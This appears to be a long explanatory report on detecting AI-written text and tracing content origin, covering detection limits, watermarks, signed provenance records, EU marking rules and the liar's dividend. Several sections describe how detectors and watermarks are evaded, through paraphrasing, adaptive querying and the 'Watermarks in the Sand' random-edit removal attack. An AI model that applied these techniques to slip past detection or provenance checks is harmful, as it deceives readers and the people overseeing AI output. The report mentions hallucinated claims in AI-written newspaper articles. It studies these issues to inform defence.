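Pessimists expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to be small because language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would produce each text exactly as often as people do, and TV would be 0. A sender can also make AI text harder to detect after generating it. Sadasivan and colleagues did this by running AI output through a paraphrasing program.

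Schnell adds that there is no single human source to compare with. A mathematician proving a lemma, a child writing in an exam and a scientist writing carefully in a second language produce very different prose. AI output also varies with the model, the prompt and any later editing. A general-purpose detector therefore has to separate every plausible kind of human writing from every plausible kind of AI writing, and good results on one pair may not carry over to another. If a sender can choose the model and the prompt, detection is limited by the smallest total variation distance (TV) the sender can achieve between AI and human writing.

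Developers can also study AI output more easily than human writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a developer can query AI systems and describe what they produce. Nobody can sample all human writers, yet a detector has to keep its false positive rate low even for writers whose work its developer has never seen.

A personal filter could avoid some of this difficulty because it would mostly read messages from people the reader knows. It could learn how her sister writes and compare each new message with that style. But an impostor can study the sister's writing too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with access to someone's public writing can imitate their style closely enough to impersonate them.

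### Evidence from many messages

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the limits but objects to judging one text at a time. Its example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. A reader can examine hundreds of the account's posts, and a difference too small to see in one post may be obvious across all of them.

Suppose that TV is 0.1. By definition, some group of texts is 10 percentage points more common in the AI's output than in people's, say 55% against 45%. One message from this group is almost no evidence that an AI wrote it. But in 400 messages, a person would send about 180 from the group and an AI about 220, give or take about 10. A filter that classified senders as AI when the count exceeded 200 would be wrong about either kind of sender only 2% of the time.

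Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. If $\delta$ is the TV for one message, the TV for $n$ independent messages from the same source is at least

$$1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

which approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. From this they derive the number of messages needed for a given AUROC:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\text{AUROC}}\right)$$

For an AUROC of 0.95, a filter would need about 15 messages if TV is 0.5 and about 370 if it is 0.1. The formula is approximate, since it assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. But the number of messages scales with $1/\delta^2$, so halving the difference between AI and human writing quadruples it.

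The bell-curve model shows how this would look to the reader if her filter wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of human senders.

| Messages from one sender | AI senders caught (TV = 0.1 per message) | AI senders caught (TV = 0.5 per message) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 4% | 95% |
| 50 | 21% | over 99% |
| 100 | 48% | over 99% |
| 200 | 84% | over 99% |
| 400 | 99% | over 99% |

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% when it judged one passage and 97% when it judged two from the same source. Under the bell-curve model, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 81%. The same passage could appear in several pairs, which may explain part of the difference. The generators tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, are also several years old. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts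 remained easier to detect than shorter ones.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) provides more recent support. It introduces a paraphraser that imitates the styles of specific people and evaded every detector tested. But as the detectors analysed more documents, human and machine writing became distinguishable again.

This helps a personal filter with persistent senders, such as the author of a daily newsletter or an online friend who has written every evening for months. It doesn't help with the fake bank email, a single short message from an address the reader has never seen. A criminal who knows how the filter works can use a new account for each message, so that no account builds up a history. Even a persistent sender may do harm early. If TV is 0.1, the filter has only an even chance of identifying him after about 100 messages, and the reader may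 have lent him money by then.

Two further problems reduce what the filter gains from each message. The first is that messages from one sender depend on each other. Ten emails in a thread about a holiday share much of their vocabulary, so they give the filter less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Chakraborty and colleagues measure this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that more messages are needed as it rises. If messages come in threads of ten and TV is 0.1, their bound gives no guarantee once the dependence within a thread exceeds about 0.056, however many messages arrive. The filter would then do better to count each thread as a single message.

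Second, a sender can make machine text harder to detect by making part of it human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers machine text in which a fraction $\alpha$ is human-like. The text's average difference from human writing falls from $\delta$ to $(1-\alpha)\delta$, so if half the text is human-like, the filter needs four times as much text.

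A personal filter that has only one message from an unknown sender could write back for more evidence before delivering it. Schnell compares detection with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. The interrogator can choose each question based on the previous answers, whereas a detector has only a finished text. The same limits apply to the whole exchange, and an AI can answer questions too, so the filter gains only if it finds questions that people and AI systems answer differently. It may be more useful to the reader to ask something that only the real sender would know, such as where the two of them last had lunch together. That would test the sender's identity, but not whether an AI wrote the reply.

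### Why chatbots don't write like everyone else

The other reply is that the limits matter in practice only if generators come close to matching human writing, and they may not do so even as they improve. In pretraining, a chatbot's underlying model learns to continue text that people wrote, which makes its writing more like theirs. Developers then post-train this base model to follow instructions, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Post-training can make the model's writing less like human writing again.

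Current detectors seem to rely heavily on the effects of post-training. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) tested them on text from base models, especially continuations of passages that a person had begun, and found that this text looked human to them. Text from post-trained models also came to look human to the detectors after the models were trained further on ordinary text, even though the researchers weren't trying to fool any detector. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings. Detectors flagged the post-trained models' continuations more often, and those continuations had less in common with a large collection of existing text.

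Some of the habits are easy to recognise. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* reviews earlier work that found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text in votes on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A developer who trains a chatbot to win such votes will get one that formats its answers in ways most people don't when they write an email.

Researchers therefore have to measure TV, which can rise or fall as models improve. It will rise if developers reward a distinctive house style. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a model that helps weak writers may produce better text than people do, which would make its text easier to detect. Developers could also raise TV by adding a watermark, though watermarks have limits. TV will fall if users tire of the house style and developers train it away, or if people start to write like chatbots. Schnell notes that human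 writers are already adapting to AI tools.

But the evidence on base models doesn't show that their TV is small. A detector trained on chatbot answers may miss a base model's text because it relies on chatbot habits, while one trained on base models might find other differences. Detectors can only establish a minimum for TV. If one catches 60% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, TV for texts like those in the test is at least 0.59. If it fails, TV could still be large, because a better detector might succeed. Nobody can calculate TV directly, because it depends on the probability of every possible text.

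This second reply should reassure the reader most about senders who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. A company that pastes a chatbot's answer into a marketing email will probably keep the chatbot's habits, but someone who wants to deceive her can choose a model without those habits. An origin filter may therefore catch a lot of harmless AI text, including her dishwasher manual, and miss more of the messages she was worried about.

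### How senders and detectors adapt

For decades, office workers learned in anti-phishing courses to look for spelling mistakes, generic greetings and awkward phrasing. Zhang and colleagues report that these signs have lost most of their value because language models write clean prose that suits the occasion. Criminals didn't have to study the courses to get this benefit. When senders do respond to a particular detector, the process usually goes like this:

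1. A developer collects human texts and the output of current generators, trains a detector to separate them and releases it.
2. Senders notice that the detector is blocking their messages, and they change what they send until its scores fall.
3. The detector misses more AI text. Its developer may be slow to find out, because people seldom report messages that they took to be human.
4. The developer collects examples of the new text, retrains the detector and releases another version. The senders then start to adapt to that one.

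Detectors can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two large collections of human and AI writing and examined which text features the detectors relied on. Those features differed a great deal between the two collections, and accuracy dropped on unfamiliar subjects or generators. The features that worked best on one collection were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting or length. Such a detector would need retraining whenever a popular new model appeared.

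Retraining works only while there is some difference left to find. If a sender lowers a detector's score by dropping the one habit it relied on but keeps a dozen others, TV hardly changes and the next version of the detector can recover. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, existing attacks defeated standard detectors but left traces of style that another kind of detector could still find. The paper's own attack then removed enough of those traces to defeat that detector on single documents. Pessimists expect TV to become so small that no amount of retraining helps. The research so far shows senders getting better at evading detection, but it can't show where the process will stop.

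The sender normally has the advantage of moving last, because the developer has to release a detector before it can screen anything, and the sender can see it before writing his message. If the reader acts on the message immediately, a detector that recognises it a month later doesn't help her. She can partly offset the sender's advantage by waiting. Her filter could hold payment requests from strangers for a day, or recheck old messages whenever the detector improves. Rechecking might expose a false friend in time, but it can't recover money she has already sent.

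Public detectors are easier to adapt to than private filters because a sender can test as many drafts as he likes and see the score for each before sending one. With a private filter, he sees only whether someone replies, and silence might mean that the filter blocked his message or that the reader ignored it.

Secrecy gives a personal filter an advantage over a public website, but only if the filter differs from other people's. If a million people use the same product, a sender can buy a copy and test his drafts on it. Secrecy also prevents honest people from finding out why the filter blocked their messages, and independent researchers from measuring how often it makes mistakes.

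### Machine origin and false claims

The theorem concerns only whether a person or an AI produced a text. Even if TV fell to 0 and nobody could ever tell from the text alone, the reader's bank would still know whether it had frozen her account.

The same mathematics applies to a filter that separates a bank's real account-freeze notices from criminals' fakes. If the criminals copy the bank's wording exactly, the total variation distance (TV) between the real and fake texts is 0, and a filter that reads only the text can do no better than guess. A filter that also checks the account can do much better, because real notices arrive only when the account is frozen. If one fake in 1,000 happens to arrive while the account is frozen, the TV between real and fake notices, each paired with the account's status, is 0.999, and the filter can catch 99.9% of the fakes without blocking any real notices.

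Schnell points out that the limits depend on what is observed, so a new observation changes them. His examples for establishing origin are signed provenance records and a writer's saved drafts. A false claim can be checked against any reliable source that addresses it, whoever wrote the message. But the investment newsletter contains no false claim to check, and even a perfect origin detector wouldn't reveal the funds it leaves out.

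## The case for trusting sources instead of inspecting content

If a reader's filter checks with her bank whether it has frozen her account, it doesn't matter how well a fake email imitates the bank's style. Supporters of source-based filtering want filters in general to work this way, by finding out where an item came from and letting the reader decide which sources to believe. An impostor with a better language model can write more convincing prose, but he still lacks the bank's signing key or a newspaper's reputation. Young and colleagues expect attention to move from spotting synthetic media to certifying authentic media.

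### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. A photograph that follows the standard goes through these steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI system creates the file and writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about how the file came to exist and what edits anyone has made.
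2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the manifest.
3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the signer.
4. A website or messaging service passes on the file, ideally with its manifest.
5. The reader's filter checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the file. It then shows her what the manifest says.

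If every check succeeds, she knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, provided the signer's security has not been breached. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who generates an image, strips out its marks and signs it again with a stolen certificate, claiming that a camera took it. The fake passes until someone reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trusted list. Young and colleagues consider signing in a well-protected data centre much safer than signing on an ordinary offline camera, and they want camera makers to build secure hardware for signing.

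An accurate manifest can mislead too. Someone could use an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph and let the manifest truthfully record the use of AI. A filter that showed only "modified with AI" would make the whole picture look doubtful. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part changed, alongside a small copy of the original.

The standard does little for most text. A PDF or an Office document can hold a manifest, but copying the text into an email leaves the manifest behind.

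### How a text watermark works

A watermark stays with copied text because the pattern is in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of the simplest designs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it scores every possible next token before choosing one. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret rule to turn the previous token into a seed for a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

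If several words would do equally well, the bonus makes a green one more likely. If only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model will almost always choose it whatever its colour. People who read the result notice nothing, but anyone who knows the secret rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

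where $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The statistic gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would contain on average.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked email of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. Marked texts of this length in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a $z$ of 8.4. With a $z$ threshold of 4, the detector flags any text with at least 129 green tokens. Unmarked text reaches that level about 3 times in 100,000, while the detector flagged 98.4% of the marked texts. For someone who knows the rule, the total variation distance between these marked texts and unmarked writing is therefore at least 0.98, even if the prose looks human.

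The formula also shows why short or rewritten text is harder to detect. At the same rate of green tokens, a 25-token phone message would contain about 20, where chance would give 12.5. Its $z$ is only 3, so the detector would miss it. If someone rewrites the second half of the 200-token email, the expected count falls to about 130 and $z$ to 4.2, barely above the threshold. Scattered changes lower $z$ more than the same number in one block, because changing a word also disrupts the test for the next word.

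Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, uses a related method. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's own watermark changes only the source of the randomness. If "grey" and "overcast" would both fit a sentence about the weather, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one Claude writes. A detector with the key can check whether a long series of such choices fits the key. Sentences with only one right answer carry no signal, so the mark is sparse in factual passages and computer code.

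### What records and watermarks do together

For images, audio and video, Young and colleagues compare signed records and watermarks separately and in combination.

| | Signed record | Watermark | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists forgery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survives a platform that strips metadata | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survives deliberate removal | No | No | No |
| Can give a high-confidence result | Yes | No | Yes |

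They also examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a record, a watermark and a fingerprint (a code computed from the content that usually stays the same after small edits). Only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest and a matching hash, or its watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The second method works for a photograph whose manifest a website has removed, but it fails if the website has also compressed the photograph, because compression changes the hash.

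Young and colleagues propose showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker evidence to forensic investigators. This would protect readers from false assurance, but their filters would show no results for most files until many more companies adopt the standard.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that systems already on the market when the rule took effect had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

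The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. About 190 organisations have signed, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the part on marking. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and that no single technique meets all four requirements. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code therefore asks for at least two layers of marking in most cases. It accepts a watermark alone for free-form text and exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from marking, so a fake bank email could easily be short enough to be exempt.

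Anthropic has applied its text watermark worldwide to Claude models launched since 2 August. By early December, its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models, back to Claude Opus 3. Some of these older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the output's randomness settings. In May 2026, OpenAI partnered with Google to put SynthID watermarks in OpenAI's images. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported before the December deadline that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio rather than text.

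### Who can read the marks

A watermark helps the reader only if her filter has access to a detector. In early December 2026, Anthropic still offered text detection only as a private preview. Eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies could apply, as could some businesses that had to check their own output, but private individuals weren't listed as eligible. The reader could use Anthropic's free checker to look for a signed record in an image, but her filter couldn't test an email for Claude's watermark.

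The code seems likely to widen access to detectors. Freshfields says that detection must in principle be free, and that regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must have free access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this by running a shared detector, or a common interface that sends each query to the right one. If they open either service to everyone, a personal filter could check for many companies' marks with one request. The code also permits detectors that run on the reader's own device, which would let her check private messages without sending them to an AI company.

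Companies have a reason to be cautious about giving people access to detectors. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker who can query a detector can use the results to learn how to defeat it, as senders do with public AI detectors. They recommend adding safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public.

Even a specialist may struggle to identify a watermark without access to a detector. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried only to establish from outside whether Claude had one. The test repeatedly asks a model to write a string of digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. A watermark should make the preferred word depend consistently on the digits. The test detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had put into a small open model, but its ten initial versions detected nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic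 says it watermarks.

A redesigned test with nearly 5,000 responses found a pattern. The result was still inconclusive under the planned analysis, because the model had refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An open model with no watermark also showed a pattern of similar size. After Anthropic later added watermarks to two other Claude models, one of them developed the same pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. A reader with a single email from an unknown model has far less evidence to examine.

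### What the marks miss

A sender who wants to deceive can use a model that adds no marks. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the open version of Google's SynthID watermark as a utility that works with any language model, but someone who runs an open model on his own computer can leave it out. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, expects ordinary people to accept automatic marks and unscrupulous people to evade them, and compares the marking rules to earlier failed attempts to make senders label spam.

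Signed records can also be lost by accident when someone takes a screenshot, changes the file's format or uploads it to a site that strips metadata. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep standard provenance data where this is technically feasible, which should help with uploads but not with screenshots.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no watermark can stop a determined attacker. It defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without seriously reducing the quality of the content, and proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version is still a good response, and to make small random changes that often preserve quality and eventually lead to very different good responses. A watermark with few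 false positives can cover only a small share of all good responses, so an attacker who keeps making these changes for long enough will almost certainly reach one without the mark, even if he doesn't have the watermark's secret key.

The argument doesn't require the new text to keep the old text's meaning, so it applies to a fraudster who will accept any email that works as well. In experiments, the method removed three text watermarks with only a slight loss of quality. The argument's assumptions should also become easier to satisfy as AI improves, so the pessimists' worry about better generators applies to source-checking here too. Weaker watermarks are still useful because they survive copying and pasting and make deception more expensive or inconvenient. Edwards expects them to remain effective in ordinary consumer and commercial use, because most people won't bother to remove them.

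Watermarks also appear on honest writing. If a woman's cousin writes her a letter in French and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude generates every word. Correcting a few commas wouldn't leave much of a pattern. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) adds that a quotation from Claude can carry the mark into another person's document. A filter that treated the watermark as a warning could block the cousin's letter and deliver a fraudster's email written with a model that doesn't add watermarks.

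The filter can make better use of marks that senders want to keep. A fraudster gains by removing a mark that identifies his text as AI-written, but the bank gains by keeping a signature that identifies it as the bank. How much a missing signature tells the filter depends on how many honest senders sign. If a share $s$ of them do and impostors never can, a missing signature multiplies the odds that the sender is an impostor by

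$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

A missing signature is stronger evidence that something is fake when more honest sources sign their work. If a bank signs 99% of its messages, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a message is fake by 100. If 5% of honest photographers sign their pictures, a missing signature raises the odds that a picture is fake by only about 5%.

### Approved senders

The reader also doesn't need marks on most items if she chooses which people and outlets to trust. In the simplest arrangement, her filter confirms each sender's identity and delivers only messages from people she trusts. Christiano's refusal to read messages from strangers is a version of this.

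Suppose 160 of her 200 daily items come from approved senders and 40 from strangers, and strangers sent 8 of the 10 deceptive items. The list stops those 8 but also blocks 32 honest items, so its false positive rate is 17% (32 of 190) and its false negative rate is 20% (2 of 10). Both are worse than the 5.6% and 17.9% of the planted-comment filter described earlier. The list's one lasting advantage is that a stranger can't get past it by writing better.

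The two deceptive items that remain come from people she trusts. A criminal may have taken over a friend's account, or the friend may have forwarded a false story in good faith. A signature wouldn't help with the forwarded story, since the friend really did send it.

### Editors and the newspaper audit

A professional editor can check claims that readers have no time to investigate, and a newspaper risks its reputation if it publishes false ones. Article 50 therefore makes an exception for edited text. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Freshfields notes that the code doesn't require publishers to record each review. Readers therefore have to trust that the review took place.

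In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 186,507 online articles collected from 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was also higher in weather coverage (27.7%) than in reports on war and conflict (4.3%). The researchers examined 200 of the flagged articles more closely, and only 7 disclosed the use of AI. They also checked 200 outlets for a public policy on AI use, and 186 had none.

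Some of the study's authors work for Pangram, and the study's result depends on Pangram's detector. But false positives are unlikely to explain the result. The paper cites an independent test that found a false positive rate of 0.08%. At that rate, at most about 150 of the nearly 17,000 articles Pangram flagged would be false positives. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4% of its "AI" labels. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the finding that thousands of these articles contained AI text.

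A weather report that an editor has checked does the reader no harm, even if an AI wrote it. But the study found claims invented by an AI (hallucinations) in 41% of the articles labelled as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in articles labelled as human. Some of that gap may come from differences between newspapers, since one with few staff may use more AI and also check less. Whatever the cause, readers whose approved list includes such a newspaper will still see its errors.

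Famous outlets have a smaller version of the problem. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guests, including senators and chief executives. A source check would confirm that a senator submitted such an article, but it wouldn't show how much of the argument was the senator's own.

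### Searching the web before November 2022

Another way to avoid AI text is to search only for material from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI text such a search would exclude. The researchers ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026.

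The date limit works well for a reader who wants to know how to prune a pear tree or what a historian wrote about the Roman army. It needs no detector and doesn't become weaker as AI improves. She should look for a copy archived at the time, since the owner of a page can rewrite it and leave the old date. The limit doesn't remove human errors or lies. It would exclude all of her 200 daily messages, and it can't help with this year's tax rules, a new medicine or anything else that has changed since 2022.

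### The cost to honest newcomers

Filtering by source is hardest on people with no reputation yet. The web study gives an idea of how many there are. It divides websites into six groups by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. In the least-connected group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the figure was 27.5%.

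A filter that trusted only well-connected sites would therefore show the reader less AI text, but still some. Blocking the least-connected group would remove about 2.6 pages without AI text for every page with it. This group contains 90% of all web domains and about two fifths of the pages in the study. The filter would block junk, but also the websites of a local plumber and a new researcher.

Signed records could make things worse for newcomers. As more of the established organisations sign their work, an unsigned item looks more suspicious. Young and colleagues want companies to prepare for this, and give the example of people who film human rights abuses on devices that can't sign the recording. Edwards worries that automated moderation will treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or untrue.

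The reader can reduce this drawback by having her filter sort strangers' messages by what they ask of her. It could deliver questions about her work, hold requests for money until someone she knows vouches for the sender, and put the rest in a folder she checks once a week. Vouching helps people who share contacts with her. A nurse in another town who has found a fault in a medical device the reader uses may share none, and the nurse's warning could sit in the folder for six days.

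## The case that private protection leaves the shared environment polluted

A filter controls only what its owner reads, but the owner also has to live with other people's decisions. Suppose the reader had a perfect filter that blocked every deceptive item and delivered everything else, including the nurse's warning. Her neighbours would still have worse filters or none. If enough of them believed a false story that the town's new water plant was poisoning children, the council might close the plant, and she would have to buy bottled water even though she had never seen the story.

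### Non-excludable goods

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines a good as non-excludable if it would be impractical or prohibitively expensive to stop people from using it once someone has provided it. Street lighting is an example. A newspaper article is usually excludable, because the publisher can charge for it, but if the article leads voters to remove a corrupt mayor, people who never bought the paper benefit too. A community's stock of reliable information is non-excludable, and so is the harm when that stock gets worse. A personal filter can clean up what its user sees, but it doesn't improve the stock of information the community shares.

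People tend to provide too little of a public good because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone still has to curate it, host it and track where it came from. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that general knowledge is partly a by-product of work people do for their own reasons, and that AI gives them less reason to do it.

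A good filter could have the same effect. Suppose the reader used to notice errors in the local paper and write to the editor. Her filter now blocks the faulty articles, so she no longer writes letters, and the paper's other readers lose her corrections.

### Elections and public policy

Suppose 52% of voters would support a new hospital if nobody deceived them. If 40% of voters have no filter, and a false story persuades one in sixteen of those to switch from yes to no, support falls by 2.5 points to 49.5%. A reader with a filter loses the hospital along with everyone else. If support had started at 60%, the same story would not have changed the result, so the damage depends on how close the vote is.

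Experiments suggest that this kind of deception can change opinions. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings of events that never happened) reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. But a drop in support in an experiment doesn't show that a politician would lose an election, and some political scientists expect small effects because fake news makes up little of what most people read.

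The vaccine stories on Facebook are a clearer example of a spillover, although they didn't involve AI. Someone who turns down a vaccine after reading a misleading story can infect a person who never read it.

### Companies, markets and courts

In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which criminals used public video and voice recordings to fake a confidential video meeting with an employee's senior colleagues. The employee joined and authorised large transfers to several accounts. The company's shareholders bear such a loss, however good the filters on their own inboxes are.

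Companies that avoid fraud still pay for the extra checks. Ferrara, who describes the Hong Kong case, calls this cost an "epistemic tax" on commerce and government. Customers presumably pay part of it through higher prices, and also wait longer for service. Ferrara treats his cases as illustrations because companies handle many incidents privately, so the cases can't be used to estimate the size of the tax. An employer might also reject an applicant because of a fabricated recording, though Ferrara's main business example is fraud.

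There is less evidence about markets. In May 2023, fake images of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites an NPR report that AI had probably made them, and the commentary site Liberty Nation says they briefly unsettled markets. An investor whose filter recognised the fakes could have bought shares while they were cheap, and such purchases help prices recover. A well-informed voter can't correct an election in a similar way, because they still have only one vote.

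In court, the mere possibility that evidence is fake can cause problems. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a hypothetical commander before the International Criminal Court who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order. He may say that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges never believe it, for example if the prosecution has to spend months proving that the video is real. According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers have already tried a similar argument, saying that a court couldn't rely on Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars because they might be deepfakes.

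### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when people know that recordings can be faked. Di Salvo's *Made for the feed* describes a strike in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed more than a hundred schoolgirls. AI-generated images circulated alongside authentic photographs of the victims and cast doubt on the authentic ones. Di Salvo also cites a researcher who saw people dismiss verified images of civilian casualties because the lighting looked too good. The dismissals spread faster than anyone could verify the pictures.

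*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest experimental test, a set of five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. When making the false claim, the politician either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

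When participants had read about the scandal, the first version of the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician. When participants had seen the video, the false claim had no clear effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, run just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

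It is less certain that the dividend comes from public awareness of fakes. In another of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the "nobody can tell" claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians may therefore benefit from lying about as much as they always did. Compared with silence, the false claims also didn't reduce trust in the media.

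Video may have become easier to deny since then. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

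That difference is large, but an apology admits fault, so the politicians who apologised may have lost support they would have kept by staying silent. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Participants' belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Most participants were students who couldn't vote for either politician.

The reader's filter could show her that the clip was genuine, perhaps by checking a signed record, but the politician would still keep the votes of people who believed the denial.

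### The sources that every filter needs

A filter can select only from what other people publish. Di Salvo argues that people now make a lot of low-quality AI content to rank well in social media algorithms, whether or not it convinces anyone. This content competes for places in the feed and so changes what everyone sees. A reader's filter can delete the junk from her feed, but it can't restore the good articles the junk displaced unless it searches elsewhere.

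Junk also takes up the time of people who maintain good sources. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites research that found growing amounts of AI content on Wikipedia, and says that sites like it need more and more moderation. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, worries that "slop spam" will undermine the social systems that sustain the scientific literature. If a false sentence gets past Wikipedia's editors, a filter may later use it as evidence when checking another claim. These papers identify a risk but don't measure how far quality has fallen. The best-connected websites still contain less AI text than obscure ones.

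AI-written books can also hurt authors who don't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human work. On Amazon, readers can suspect any book whose origin they can't verify, so these authors may lose sales.

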